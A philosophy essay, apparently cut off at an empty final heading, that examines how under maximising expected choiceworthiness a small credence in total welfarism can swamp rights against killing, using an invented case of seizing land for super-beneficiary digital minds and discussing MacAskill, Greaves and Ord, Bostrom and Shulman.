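# When vast welfare stakes override rights under moral uncertainty

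## Moral uncertainty, rights and the case used throughout

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which basic moral principles are true. Someone may know every relevant fact about a choice and still not know what she ought to do, because she is unsure whether, for instance, it is ever right to kill one person to save several. A prominent proposal is that she should weigh each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and by how much is at stake in the choice if it is. This proposal is natural but awkward for human rights, because some moral theories count welfare without any upper limit. If enough welfare is at stake, a small degree of belief in such a theory can outweigh near certainty that people have rights not to be killed or dispossessed.

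Catholic theologians argued over a form of the question in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Sustained modern work dates from Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). The fullest treatment since then is MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which opens with two cases. In the first, Alice has £20, which would buy either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do but is unsure whether she must give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations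 to distant strangers are. In the second, a government is deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know that the tax would make people now alive poorer and, by slowing climate change, leave people in the future better off on balance, but they do not know how to weigh the two groups' interests against each other.

More research into mosquitoes or the climate would not settle either case. This differs from ordinary factual uncertainty, where a doctor who does not know which of two pills cures and which kills could find out from a laboratory test.

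It may be a mistake to handle factual and moral uncertainty by different rules, even though they differ. MacAskill and colleagues argue this with the case of Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also has no idea whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which attributes make a being a person in the morally relevant sense. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different treatment, Sophie might have to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she had before she could decide what to eat, which seems bizarre.

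Moral truths, unlike the behaviour of pills, could not have been otherwise, but we can still assign probabilities to moral claims, as we can to mathematical ones. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π can reasonably give a probability of one in ten to its being a 7, and pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject the parallel and hold that a person's doubts about basic morality have no bearing on what she ought to do.

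### Credence, choiceworthiness and the expected sum

The weighing needs two quantities, credence and choiceworthiness. A credence is a degree of belief in a theory or claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the relevant credences are those a person actually has or those her evidence supports. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. Those reasons need not depend on the option's consequences. For example, a theory on which lying is wrong regardless of its consequences can give lying a very low choiceworthiness.

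Multiplying the two and adding up gives the rule that most of the argument about rights turns on. To maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is to choose the option with the highest sum, over all the theories in which one has some credence, of credence times choiceworthiness. For an option A and theories 1 to n, with credences p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

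Here CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to theory 1, and so on. MEC is modelled on the expected value of a bet. In an example from *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024), someone who wants as many dollars as possible can have $49 for sure or toss a fair coin for $100 or nothing. The toss is worth $50 on average, so she should choose the toss. MEC treats moral theories as the sides of the coin and choiceworthiness as the money.

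Adding the same number to every score that a theory gives, say 50 to each option, raises every option's expected choiceworthiness by the same amount and so does not change their ranking. A theory's stakes are the differences in choiceworthiness between the options according to that theory, and MEC's ranking depends only on these stakes and on the credences. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten makes its stakes ten times as large, which can reverse the ranking.

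A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows why people are drawn to MEC, which takes stakes into account, over simply following whichever theory seems likeliest. Someone can bring a very slight benefit to a human being by doing massive harm to some animals, and her credence that those animals matter morally is 49 per cent. If she followed only the likelier theory, she would go ahead, which seems reckless. Rival decision rules do exist that ignore stakes or limit their influence.

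### How the rule can protect a constraint

It would be easy to suppose that a rule built on adding and multiplying must favour moral theories that are themselves about adding up benefits. Baker gives an example that goes the other way. A woman could avoid a trivial social awkwardness by telling a lie. She has a credence of one third in Kantian deontology, a theory on which lying is a serious wrong, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure over pain. The lie would produce slightly more pleasure. Baker assigns these numbers and adds that they are only for illustration:

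| Option | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

The expected choiceworthiness of telling the truth is (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 1) = 4. For lying, it is (1/3 × −100) + (2/3 × 2) = −32. So under MEC, someone who is two-thirds confident that she ought to lie should still tell the truth.

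Honesty comes out ahead because much more is at stake on the Kantian theory. The two options differ by 110 units on that theory and by one unit on the utilitarian theory. Weighted by credence, that is about 36.7 units in favour of honesty against about 0.7 in favour of the lie. Any Kantian stakes above 2 units would have given the same result, but the comparison requires both columns to use the same unit. Baker grants that they do for the sake of argument, and whether this is ever true is a serious question.

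Many people are unsure whether it is wrong to lie, steal or kill when the results would be better. The example suggests that under MEC even a minority credence in a strict prohibition can be enough to keep them from doing it, which seems to help defenders of rights. But the prohibition has this influence because of its large stakes, and under MEC large stakes that arise elsewhere count in the same way.

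### Constraints, absolute and otherwise

The prohibition on lying in Baker's example is an agent-centred constraint, or constraint for short. A constraint is a moral reason against doing a certain type of act that holds even when the act would prevent more acts of the same type. If the only way to stop two murders is to commit one, a constraint against killing still counts against committing it. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) describes constraints as restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good, and distinguishes them from duties that come from special relationships, such as a parent's duty to her child. Theories that contain constraints are deontological. In consequentialist theories, by contrast, the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are.

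The standard example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If nothing else is at stake, consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. Most people are appalled by this, and one of the main attractions of deontological theories is that they can account for this reaction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains.

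The best-known account of the basis for such constraints, at least in political philosophy, is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick observed that a person may sensibly accept a loss now for a greater benefit later, since both fall within her own life. Society, he argued, has no life of its own in which one citizen's loss could be balanced by other people's gains, so officials who sacrifice her for their benefit have used one person to benefit different people. He concluded that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to people in pursuit of a goal, however valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* stresses that these rights bind groups and political institutions as much as individuals. His paradigm is the right not to be killed, but he thought a state should also protect property rights.

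Constraints raise a well-known puzzle. If violating a right is so bad, why is it wrong to violate one to prevent five violations? As Rawling points out in *Deontology*, a consequentialist would say that intentional killings are bad and that we should therefore aim for as few as possible, even if that means committing one. Deontologists commonly answer that each person's duty is not to kill, rather than to keep the total number of killings down. Philosophers still argue over whether that answer is good enough, which gives even a convinced believer in rights some reason to keep their credence below 1.

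Defenders of constraints also disagree about how strong those constraints are. On the absolutist view, no amount of good can justify breaking one. Roman Catholic moral theologians have traditionally held this view about the intentional killing of the innocent, and Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". The usual test is a case in which a hidden nuclear device will kill ten, a thousand or a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. An absolutist must say that the torture is wrong however many people would die, which many find unbelievable.

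Threshold deontologists think a constraint holds until the consequences of respecting it become bad enough, at which point the consequences determine what is permissible. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, it is wrong to torture one innocent person to save two others but permissible to do so to save a thousand. In some versions the threshold is higher for graver wrongs, so it takes far more to justify trampling a baby than trampling a snail.

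It is hard to justify any particular threshold, such as a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology describes a worse problem, raised by Larry Alexander. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it might be permissible to put one more person in danger, because it would then be permissible to kill an innocent person to save everyone else, including the person added. Threshold views are still popular because the alternative is to let the million die.

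They are also easy to put into numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty suggests that if a constraint against killing gives way only when the killing would save a thousand or more innocent people, it is natural to count one killing as a thousand times as bad as one death the agent merely allows. An absolute constraint cannot be represented this way, because if each life saved adds the same amount, enough of them will outweigh any finite number assigned to the killing.

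### The land case

A single invented case brings these pieces together. A government controls a territory where a million people live. It has two options:

- Keep: leave the people on their land.
- Seize: take the land, killing the people who live there, and use it to support new beings who will enjoy enormous welfare.

These new beings would be super-beneficiaries, who would gain far more welfare from a given amount of resources than a human does. They do not exist yet, and under Keep they never will, so nobody dies or suffers for lack of the land. The officials who must decide know all this for certain, but they do not know which of two moral theories is true.

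Welfarism here is the total view that an option is better the more welfare it produces, with no upper limit. Each additional happy being adds as much value as it would if the others did not exist. The rights theory includes a thousand-to-one threshold constraint against killing and the claim that benefits to beings who would not otherwise exist give no reason to kill.

All the figures are illustrative, and the unit throughout is the value of saving one life:

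| Option | Welfarism | Rights theory |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 |
| Seize | +10¹² | −10⁹ |

The welfarist figure of a trillion already subtracts a million units for the million deaths, which barely changes the total. On the rights theory, a million killings at 1,000 units each come to a billion. That figure is if anything too low, because it leaves out the theft of the land. Keep is set to zero on both theories for convenience, since only the difference between the options matters.

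The protection that the rights theory gives the million people depends partly on the constraint and partly on the claim about the new beings, which limits whose benefits can override the constraint. Without that claim, the new beings' welfare would count on the rights theory too, and a gain of a trillion units would far exceed the billion needed to override the constraint. The rights theory would then favour Seize by about 999 billion units, and the officials would face no conflict between the theories.

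That view resembles the common belief that there is an obligation not to create a being whose life would be bad, but no obligation to create one whose life would be good. There might still be some reason to create happy beings even if no one is obliged to, so the rights theory requires the stronger claim that no such reason counts in favour of killing. A believer in rights could instead reject this claim and make the constraint absolute, but then no single finite number would represent the wrong of Seize.

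As the case stands, both theories have finite stakes, measured in a common unit. Seize is better than Keep by 10¹² units according to welfarism, and Keep is better than Seize by 10⁹ units according to the rights theory. The only missing inputs are the officials' credences in the two theories. MEC recommends Seize if their credence in welfarism is above a certain point, called the break-even credence, and Keep if it is below.

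## The swamping argument, premise by premise

If the officials follow MEC, a theory that they think very unlikely can settle what they do with the land, provided that enough is at stake according to it. Philosophers call this swamping. The argument that welfarism can swamp human rights has five premises:

1. People who are unsure which moral theory is true should maximise expected choiceworthiness.
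2. Welfarism deserves some credence above zero.
3. According to welfarism, the stakes have no upper limit.
4. The stakes according to welfarism and the stakes according to the rights theory share a common unit.
5. According to the rights theory, the stakes are finite, and they do not grow as the welfare on offer grows.

It follows that officials with any credence in welfarism should, under MEC, kill the people on the land if the new beings would gain enough welfare. This holds even if the officials are 99.99 per cent sure of the rights theory.

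The second half of premise 5 matters because if killing a million people became worse in proportion to the welfare it produced, a larger gain might never outweigh the wrong. But that would be an odd view of rights, since the wrong done to the people on the land doesn't seem to depend on how happy their successors would be.

### The break-even credence

Let V be the welfare gain from Seize according to welfarism, and D the disvalue of Seize according to the rights theory. Let p be the officials' credence in welfarism, with the remaining 1 − p in the rights theory. Keep scores zero on both theories, so its expected choiceworthiness is zero. For Seize it is:

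EC(Seize) = p × V − (1 − p) × D

MEC recommends Seize when this sum is above zero, which means that p × V is greater than (1 − p) × D. Adding p × D to both sides gives p × (V + D) > D, and dividing by V + D gives the break-even credence:

p > D / (D + V)

In the land case D is 10⁹ and V is 10¹², so the break-even credence is 1/1001, or about 0.1 per cent. Suppose the officials have a credence of 1 per cent in welfarism. Welfarism then adds 0.01 × 10¹², or 10 billion units, to the expected value of Seize, and the rights theory subtracts 0.99 × 10⁹, or 990 million units. Seize is ahead by about 9 billion units, although the officials are 99 per cent sure that it would be an enormous wrong.

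The break-even credence keeps falling as the welfare gain rises:

| Welfare gain (V), with D fixed at 10⁹ | Break-even credence in welfarism |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1 in 2 |
| 10¹² | 1 in 1,001 |
| 10¹⁵ | about 1 in a million |
| 10¹⁸ | about 1 in a billion |

A stricter constraint raises the break-even credence, but only by a finite amount. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) consider a constraint that permits killing one person only when doing so would save ten thousand lives. With that threshold, D in the land case is 10¹⁰ and the break-even credence is 1/101, about 1 per cent. Ten times as much welfare would bring it back down to 1/1001.

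The break-even credence depends only on the ratio of V to D, so the size of the territory makes no difference in itself. Doubling the land, the people on it and the new beings who replace them would double both V and D and leave the ratio the same. The break-even credence falls as the welfare gained per person killed rises. In the land case that gain is a million units, while the rights theory assigns a thousand units to each killing.

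Real officials would also have some credence in other theories. Scepticism about morality in general would not protect the million people, even though it would leave less credence for welfarism, because a theory on which all options are equally good adds the same amount to each of them. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, describe someone who has a credence of 99.9 per cent in such a theory and divides the other 0.1 per cent equally between two ordinary theories. Under MEC she should rank her options exactly as if she had a credence of one half in each ordinary theory. So MEC would still favour Seize if the officials had a credence of one in a million in welfarism, one in ten thousand in the rights theory, and the rest in the view that nothing matters.

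### Why someone might accept the premises

MacAskill and Ord defend premise 1 by pointing out that people are uncertain about many kinds of propositions, whether biological or non-biological, necessary or contingent. Nobody thinks each kind needs its own theory of rational choice, so MacAskill and Ord think it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral propositions. Since expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty, they take MEC to be the default for moral uncertainty.

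Their defence is conditional. If another account turned out to be right for factual uncertainty, such as one that gives extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes, they say they would apply it to moral theories too. Premise 1 therefore combines two claims, that the same rule should govern both kinds of uncertainty and that this rule is to maximise an expectation. Someone could accept the first and reject the second.

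In Baker's case of the lie, MEC upheld a prohibition. A believer in rights who welcomed MEC there also needs to explain why the same reasoning should not apply when the larger stakes are on the other side.

Premise 2 is hard to deny outright. On the usual understanding of credence, giving a theory zero credence means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind about it. MacAskill and colleagues use this point in defence of absolutism, which they think is false. They can imagine evidence for it, such as all their intellectual peers coming to accept it after long reflection. The same applies to welfarism, which already has able defenders.

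Population ethics gives a further reason for some credence in the total view. The best-known objection to the view is that it implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Most people find this very hard to believe. But Greaves and Ord explain that impossibility theorems show that any view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion has other implications that are also hard to believe, such as that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. They conclude that an honest inquirer has to be uncertain.

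This supports the total view as a ranking of outcomes. It does not by itself support killing people to bring about the best outcome, and Greaves and Ord note that the total view is compatible with side constraints on how one pursues the good. The officials' credence in welfarism, as a theory of what to do in the land case, should therefore be lower than their credence in the total view, but it may still exceed the break-even point. Someone who has a credence of 20 per cent in the total view, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that no constraint applies if that view is true, has a credence of 1 per cent that the view is true and no constraint applies. This is ten times the break-even point.

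Premise 3 only describes one theory, so it can be true even if the theory is false. Someone who thinks the value of welfare has an upper limit can accept the premise. Baker points out that this person still faces the argument unless she is certain of the limit, because any credence in an unlimited version of the theory is enough for the argument to work.

The land case meets premise 4 by stipulation, since saving one existing person's life is worth one unit on both theories. There is a large, separate dispute about whether anything could make such a comparison true. The case meets premise 5 because the constraint has a threshold. An absolutist could try to escape the argument by treating the killing as infinitely bad, but that creates other difficulties.

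### What swamping is not

A right that gives way at a threshold is different from a right that is swamped, so a believer in rights who already accepts that rights give way when enough is at stake has not thereby accepted the swamping argument. Suppose the officials are certain that the rights theory is true, and that killing the million people would stop a plague that will otherwise kill two billion others. The theory's threshold is a thousand lives saved for each person killed, or one billion in all, so they should kill the million. That conclusion does not depend on their credence in welfarism.

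In the land case, the threshold is never reached because the new beings' gains do not count towards it. On the rights theory, Seize is just as wrong when V is 10¹⁵ as when it is 10¹². More welfare makes a difference only because the officials have some credence in welfarism. Without that credence, MEC would not recommend Seize, however large V was.

Swamping is also easy to confuse with Pascal's mugging, Nick Bostrom's problem about factual probabilities. A mugger promises someone who maximises expected value an astronomical amount of value in exchange for her wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but she cannot rule out that he is telling the truth. If the promised amount is large enough, even a tiny probability of getting it is worth more than the wallet.

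Baker treats a moral theory with very high stakes as the counterpart of the mugger. The two cases have the same structure, but they differ in two ways that matter here. First, the woman with the wallet will almost certainly give it up for nothing, whereas the officials know that the new beings will exist and will be extremely happy. They doubt only whether this could justify the killing. Second, the land case doesn't depend on a tiny credence. One in a thousand is a risk that people take seriously in medicine and engineering, so someone who ignores the mugger because his promise is absurdly improbable may not be able to ignore welfarism for the same reason. The cases become more alike as V rises and the break-even credence falls towards one in a billion.

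Factual doubt can be combined with moral doubt. It helps the people on the land, but a large enough V can offset it. If there were only one chance in a thousand that the new beings would feel anything, the expected welfare gain would fall from 10¹² to about 10⁹, and the break-even credence would rise to about one half. With the same factual doubt but a V of 10¹⁵, the break-even credence would be about 1/1001.

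Finally, a theory that wins because people believe it isn't swamping its rival. If the officials had a credence of 80 per cent in welfarism, MEC would recommend Seize, but so would following the likelier theory. When the stakes on both theories are equal, the break-even credence is one half. So in the land case welfarism swamps the rights theory only if the officials' credence in it is between 1/1001 and 1/2. Above that range, they believe the killing is probably justified, and anyone who wants to protect the million people has to argue with them about welfarism itself.

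### Earlier versions of the argument

MacAskill and colleagues credit the problem to Jacob Ross. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006), Ross argued that whether we should accept or reject an ethical theory as a basis for action depends on its probability and its disparity. A theory's disparity is the difference between the value of the best option and the average value of the others, according to that theory. On this approach we should reject a theory on which no option is better than any other, however probable it is, because we lose nothing by ignoring it if it is true. The worry about swamping arises when a theory's disparity is so large that its probability hardly matters.

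Ross suggested two replies. One was to accept the conclusion, however counterintuitive. The other was that if the person in such a case deserves criticism, it is for having more than an infinitesimal credence in so fanatical a theory, not for acting on it. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. They think it would be overconfident to have an infinitesimal credence in a theory that serious philosophers have held. They also object that accepting the conclusion "simply breaks MEC", because for almost any option, a person should have some credence that it is infinitely right and some that it is infinitely wrong, which leaves its expected choiceworthiness undefined.

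Their objection to accepting the conclusion depends on infinite stakes, so it does not apply to the land case. All the numbers there are finite, and MEC gives a definite answer, which is to seize the land. Someone can follow Ross's first reply and accept this without any mathematical trouble. The only obstacle is that the conclusion is so hard to believe.

Greaves and Ord worked out a finite version in detail for population ethics. They considered someone who divides her credence among the total view and several rivals, including the view that average welfare is what matters and the view that only people who already exist count. They then examined various choices as the number of people affected grows. In one choice, the present generation can make itself slightly better off by accepting a slightly higher risk of human extinction. The total view favours safety more strongly the more future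 people there would be, without limit. The rival views either favour safety too or favour the risk by an amount that stays below a fixed bound. So for any credence in the total view above zero, a large enough future population makes safety the better choice in expectation. They say that the total view "overpowers" the others.

They also gave figures that they describe as rough. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and the present generation could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare. The reduction in risk is worth 700 million lives in expectation, and the sacrifice is equivalent to seven million. On the total view, the net gain is 693 million lives, which is 99 times the loss on a view that counts only existing people. The break-even credence in the total view is therefore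 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. In a second example, people now alive accept a tenth less welfare for a century so that humanity can settle 100,000 other planets. The ratio is then about a hundred million to one, so a credence of about one in a hundred million is enough. Both results assume that the two views agree about the value of benefits to people who already exist.

These sacrifices reduce welfare but don't kill anyone. Believers in rights might accept that we should give up a tenth of our welfare on a one-in-a-hundred-million credence and still refuse to kill anyone on that basis. But under MEC, the killing changes the calculation only by making D larger. According to Greaves and Ord, a rival theory can avoid being overpowered in choices like these only if its opposition also grows without limit as the population grows, and they doubt that any serious candidate in population ethics meets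 this condition. The rights theory does not meet it, because D depends on who is killed, not on who replaces them.

Some philosophers hold that creating a person makes the world better only if her welfare is above some critical level, which is higher than the point at which a life becomes worth living. Greaves and Ord note that credence in such views can reduce or even reverse the pull towards larger populations if the extra lives would be mediocre. Such credence would do little to protect the people on the land, because the new beings' lives would be far above any plausible critical level.

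Greaves and Ord also mention, and set aside, a crude way for one theory to overpower another. Any theory can be made "hysterical" by having everything matter a million times more than it did before. They suggest having a very low credence in such theories, which seems reasonable. This reply is less convincing against welfarism in the land case, where welfarism and the rights theory give the same value to saving an existing person's life. The stakes are larger under welfarism because it counts more welfare, without inflating the value of each unit.

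MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone is unsure whether to accept total utilitarianism or prior-existence utilitarianism, which leaves out the welfare of possible future people. The natural way to compare the two theories is to assume that they agree about the value of people who exist now. About seven billion people existed when MacAskill and colleagues wrote, and they estimate the expected number of future people to be at least tens of trillions, assuming a one-in-ten chance that humanity survives as long as a typical mammal species. So almost any decision that affects the long-term future would go the way total utilitarianism recommends, even if one's credence in it is very small.

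### Teller's fear and whether it is a fair comparison

MacAskill and colleagues deny that this shows the comparison between the two theories has gone wrong, and they defend their position with an example from physics. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might set off a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done extensive calculations, even a small probability of this would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Nobody would have concluded that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seemed. They argue that, similarly, if more is at stake according to one moral theory than another, we should represent the stakes that way and let that theory have more influence.

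I think this is right as far as it goes.

The officials would be thinking wishfully if they decided that welfarism must assign a lower value to a trillion units of welfare just because they dislike what follows from the higher one.

The example does less to support premise 4, because the harms it compares already share a unit. A single moral view can weigh the deaths that Teller feared against any deaths that the bomb might prevent. We need a separate argument to show that the disvalue of violating a right and the value of creating a happy being belong on one scale.

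Teller's case also seems reassuring for a reason unrelated to MEC. Everyone agreed that burning the atmosphere would be terrible, and taking the possibility seriously meant delaying a test. In the land case, taking welfarism seriously means killing a million people, which is a monstrous crime according to the theory the officials think is almost certainly true.

A closer factual parallel would also involve killing. Suppose someone is certain of the rights theory, with its threshold of a thousand lives, and has a one in 500 chance of saving a million people by killing an innocent man. The expected number of lives saved is 2,000. If the threshold applies to expected numbers, she should kill him, even though he would almost certainly die for nothing and many people would refuse to do it.

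This parallel supports MacAskill and colleagues' view that moral and factual uncertainty raise the same difficulty. They grant that it is worrying if maximising an expectation requires people to act on tiny probabilities of enormous value, but they regard this as a general problem for decision theory, unrelated to comparing moral theories. That seems a fair defence of premise 4 but a weak one of premise 1, since a rule that gives troubling verdicts about both kinds of uncertainty faces a more serious objection than a rule that gives them about only one. Baker also doubts that the remedies decision theorists have proposed for factual cases will work for moral ones.

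Teller's hypothesis also differs from welfarism in that it could dominate the decision only until physicists had done the calculations. The officials have no comparable way to get their credence in welfarism below one in a thousand, let alone one in a million. They can read more moral philosophy, but that won't remove the arguments that made them uncertain.

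## Where the vast stakes come from, and what leaving humans a share costs

The officials may be unable to argue their credence in welfarism down to one in a thousand, but they can ask where the welfare gain of a trillion units comes from, since the land case simply assumes it. Any such figure is the amount of resources available multiplied by the welfare that each unit of resources yields. There are reasons to think both quantities could be vast, but they do not threaten the people on the land equally.

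### How many lives there could be

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying the settlement of other stars. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars. A computer built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. On these assumptions, humanity forgoes about 10³⁸ potential lives for each century of delay, or 10²⁹ per second.

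Some people doubt that a simulated person would be conscious. Bostrom also gave an estimate that counts only biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time, and more than ten trillion potential lives would still be lost with each second of delay.

The stakes are also this large on many views other than classical utilitarianism. Bostrom points out that the loss is enormous even if a good life consists in meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as a person's welfare does not count for less because many others are happy too or because she lives later. Only a significant part of the good has to meet these conditions.

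Bostrom used these numbers to argue for caution, not to justify harming anyone. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he argued, whether humanity ever settles the stars matters far more than when. For a utilitarian, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent settlement is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A believer in rights could usually act on this argument without breaking any constraint.

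His two estimates use the same stars, but the first is 10¹⁵ times as large as the second because a star could support 10²⁵ simulated people but only ten billion biological ones.

### Beings that gain more from the same resources

Nozick imagined the extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*: a utility monster that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. He meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Derek Parfit observed that it is hard to picture one life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. But a large enough population raises the same problem and is easy to imagine.

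In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that such beings could exist. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary", since "utility monster" is an insulting name for a being with an extraordinarily good life. Their candidates are digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, and they describe nine ways these might get more welfare than humans do from the same resources.

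Some of these would reduce the resources needed to support a life. Virtual goods tend to cost less than physical ones, and a digital mind wouldn't suffer from disease, pollution or old age. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Software is also easy to copy, so a few digital minds could soon become a huge population.

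Others would make each life better. Human pleasures evolved to help our ancestors reproduce, not to make them happy, and they are dulled by boredom and tolerance. Designers could leave those limits out. They might also create pleasures more intense than any humans have. A few moments in a fire can destroy all of an animal's remaining chances to reproduce, whereas no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains much stronger than our best pleasures, and an engineered mind could have pleasures as intense as those pains.

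Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running faster takes more hardware, so it does not necessarily yield more life per unit of resources. But it would let an existing being use extra wealth to gain more years of experience, which humans can rarely do.

The argument doesn't depend on equating welfare with pleasure. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, designers could create minds that want things they already have, such as a universe with at least fourteen stars. If it consists in knowledge, friendship and achievement, a mind that never lost its motivation might have more of all three. Shulman and Bostrom admit that superhumanly strong preferences are harder to make sense of, because there is no agreed way to compare the strength of preferences between minds. They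 also think it would be a coincidence if minds of human size happened to produce the most welfare for the resources they use.

Shulman and Bostrom say that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. This is true only up to a point, because most of the routes require digital minds to be conscious. Shulman and Bostrom assume this, and if they are wrong, those routes all fail together.

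David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the original paper conflates one being's claim with the claims of many. It defines a super-beneficiary as an individual that is unusually good at turning resources into its own welfare, but its list of ways such beings could arise begins with fast reproduction. The ease of copying digital minds is a reason to expect many of them, but it does not show that they would, individually or together, get more welfare from the same resources than humans would.

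This seems right, and it matters when the resources are a fixed area of land. The number of digital minds the land could support depends on how much each needs to run, so fast copying raises V only if each copy needs little. Welfarism gives a million units of welfare the same value whether they go to one being or are split among a million. But some defenders of rights deny that many small claims can add up to outweigh one person's claim to her life, so it matters a great deal to them whether the competing claim is one being's large claim or many beings' small ones.

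### Losing out without any violation

Shulman and Bostrom think some of this concerns even a believer in rights who is certain that welfarism is false. Even if nobody ever kills or robs anyone, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and to scarce natural resources.

Suppose a government pays every citizen a basic income, and digital minds with at least the moral status of humans multiply quickly. An equal payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spent the money where it did the most good, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. If digital minds could vote, they would soon be an overwhelming majority and control taxes and property law.

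Mathers replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else, so a government could presumably pay humans more because they need more. Larger payments to humans could therefore be fair, but Mathers sets aside whether the government could afford them. Shulman and Bostrom themselves suggest limiting reproduction. They argue that if humans could have a baby every few minutes, we would surely restrict how many children people had, so similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory.

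These problems arise even without MEC or any credence in welfarism, but only once the new beings exist and the rights theory can no longer disregard them as merely possible. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar, who argued that this gives humans a moral reason to oppose creating such beings.

### Leaving humans a share

Creating super-beneficiaries might still be good for everyone if humans kept enough for themselves. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

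- Humans get 100 per cent of resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 100 per cent.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent, and humans get 0.01 per cent.

They say that for a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world so rich that a ten-thousandth of its wealth would be far more than humans have now. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) repeats these percentages.

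The human figure is the less well supported of the two. Mathers notes that they do not explain it, and that it presumably relies on extra wealth making less and less difference to people who are already rich. Bostrom had questioned that assumption in *Astronomical Waste*, suggesting that advanced technology might let people use vast resources to expand their minds and live for billions of subjective years. If so, people who got 0.01 per cent might be missing out on a great deal. But missing out on that is very different from being killed, and the people on the land first need protection from being killed.

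The land case so far has offered the officials all or nothing. Suppose now that the trillion units would come from all the resources the government controls, and that the people's land makes up only 1/10,000 of these. Nobody lives on the rest or has any claim to it, and the new beings' welfare is proportional to the resources they get. The officials then have a third option, Share, in which the million people keep their land and the new beings get everything else:

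| Option | Welfarism | Rights theory |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 0 |
| Share | +999.9 billion | 0 |
| Seize | +1,000 billion | −1 billion |

Under MEC, Share beats Keep at any credence in welfarism above zero, since it is vastly better according to welfarism and no worse according to the rights theory. Seize is still the best option according to welfarism, but it is better than Share by only 100 million units, or 10⁸. To compare the two, the officials should put this difference into the break-even formula in place of the full trillion:

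10⁹ / (10⁹ + 10⁸) = 10/11, or about 91 per cent

Without Share, the threshold credence in welfarism for choosing Seize was about 0.1 per cent, so officials with a credence of 1 per cent had to choose it. With Share available, taking the land adds 0.01 × 10⁸, or 1 million units, to the expected sum, and the killing subtracts 990 million, so they should leave the people alone.

Shulman and Bostrom briefly discuss how uncertainty about the value of creating happy beings might affect such a choice. Depending on how we handle the uncertainty, they say, we might have to spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if we think this is probably not the best use of resources, or set something aside for existing humans even if we think it would probably be better not to. They find the second conclusion more plausible. Bargaining between theories could lead to it, but so can MEC, under which officials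 who were 80 per cent confident in welfarism would still have to choose Share.

### What the violation itself gains

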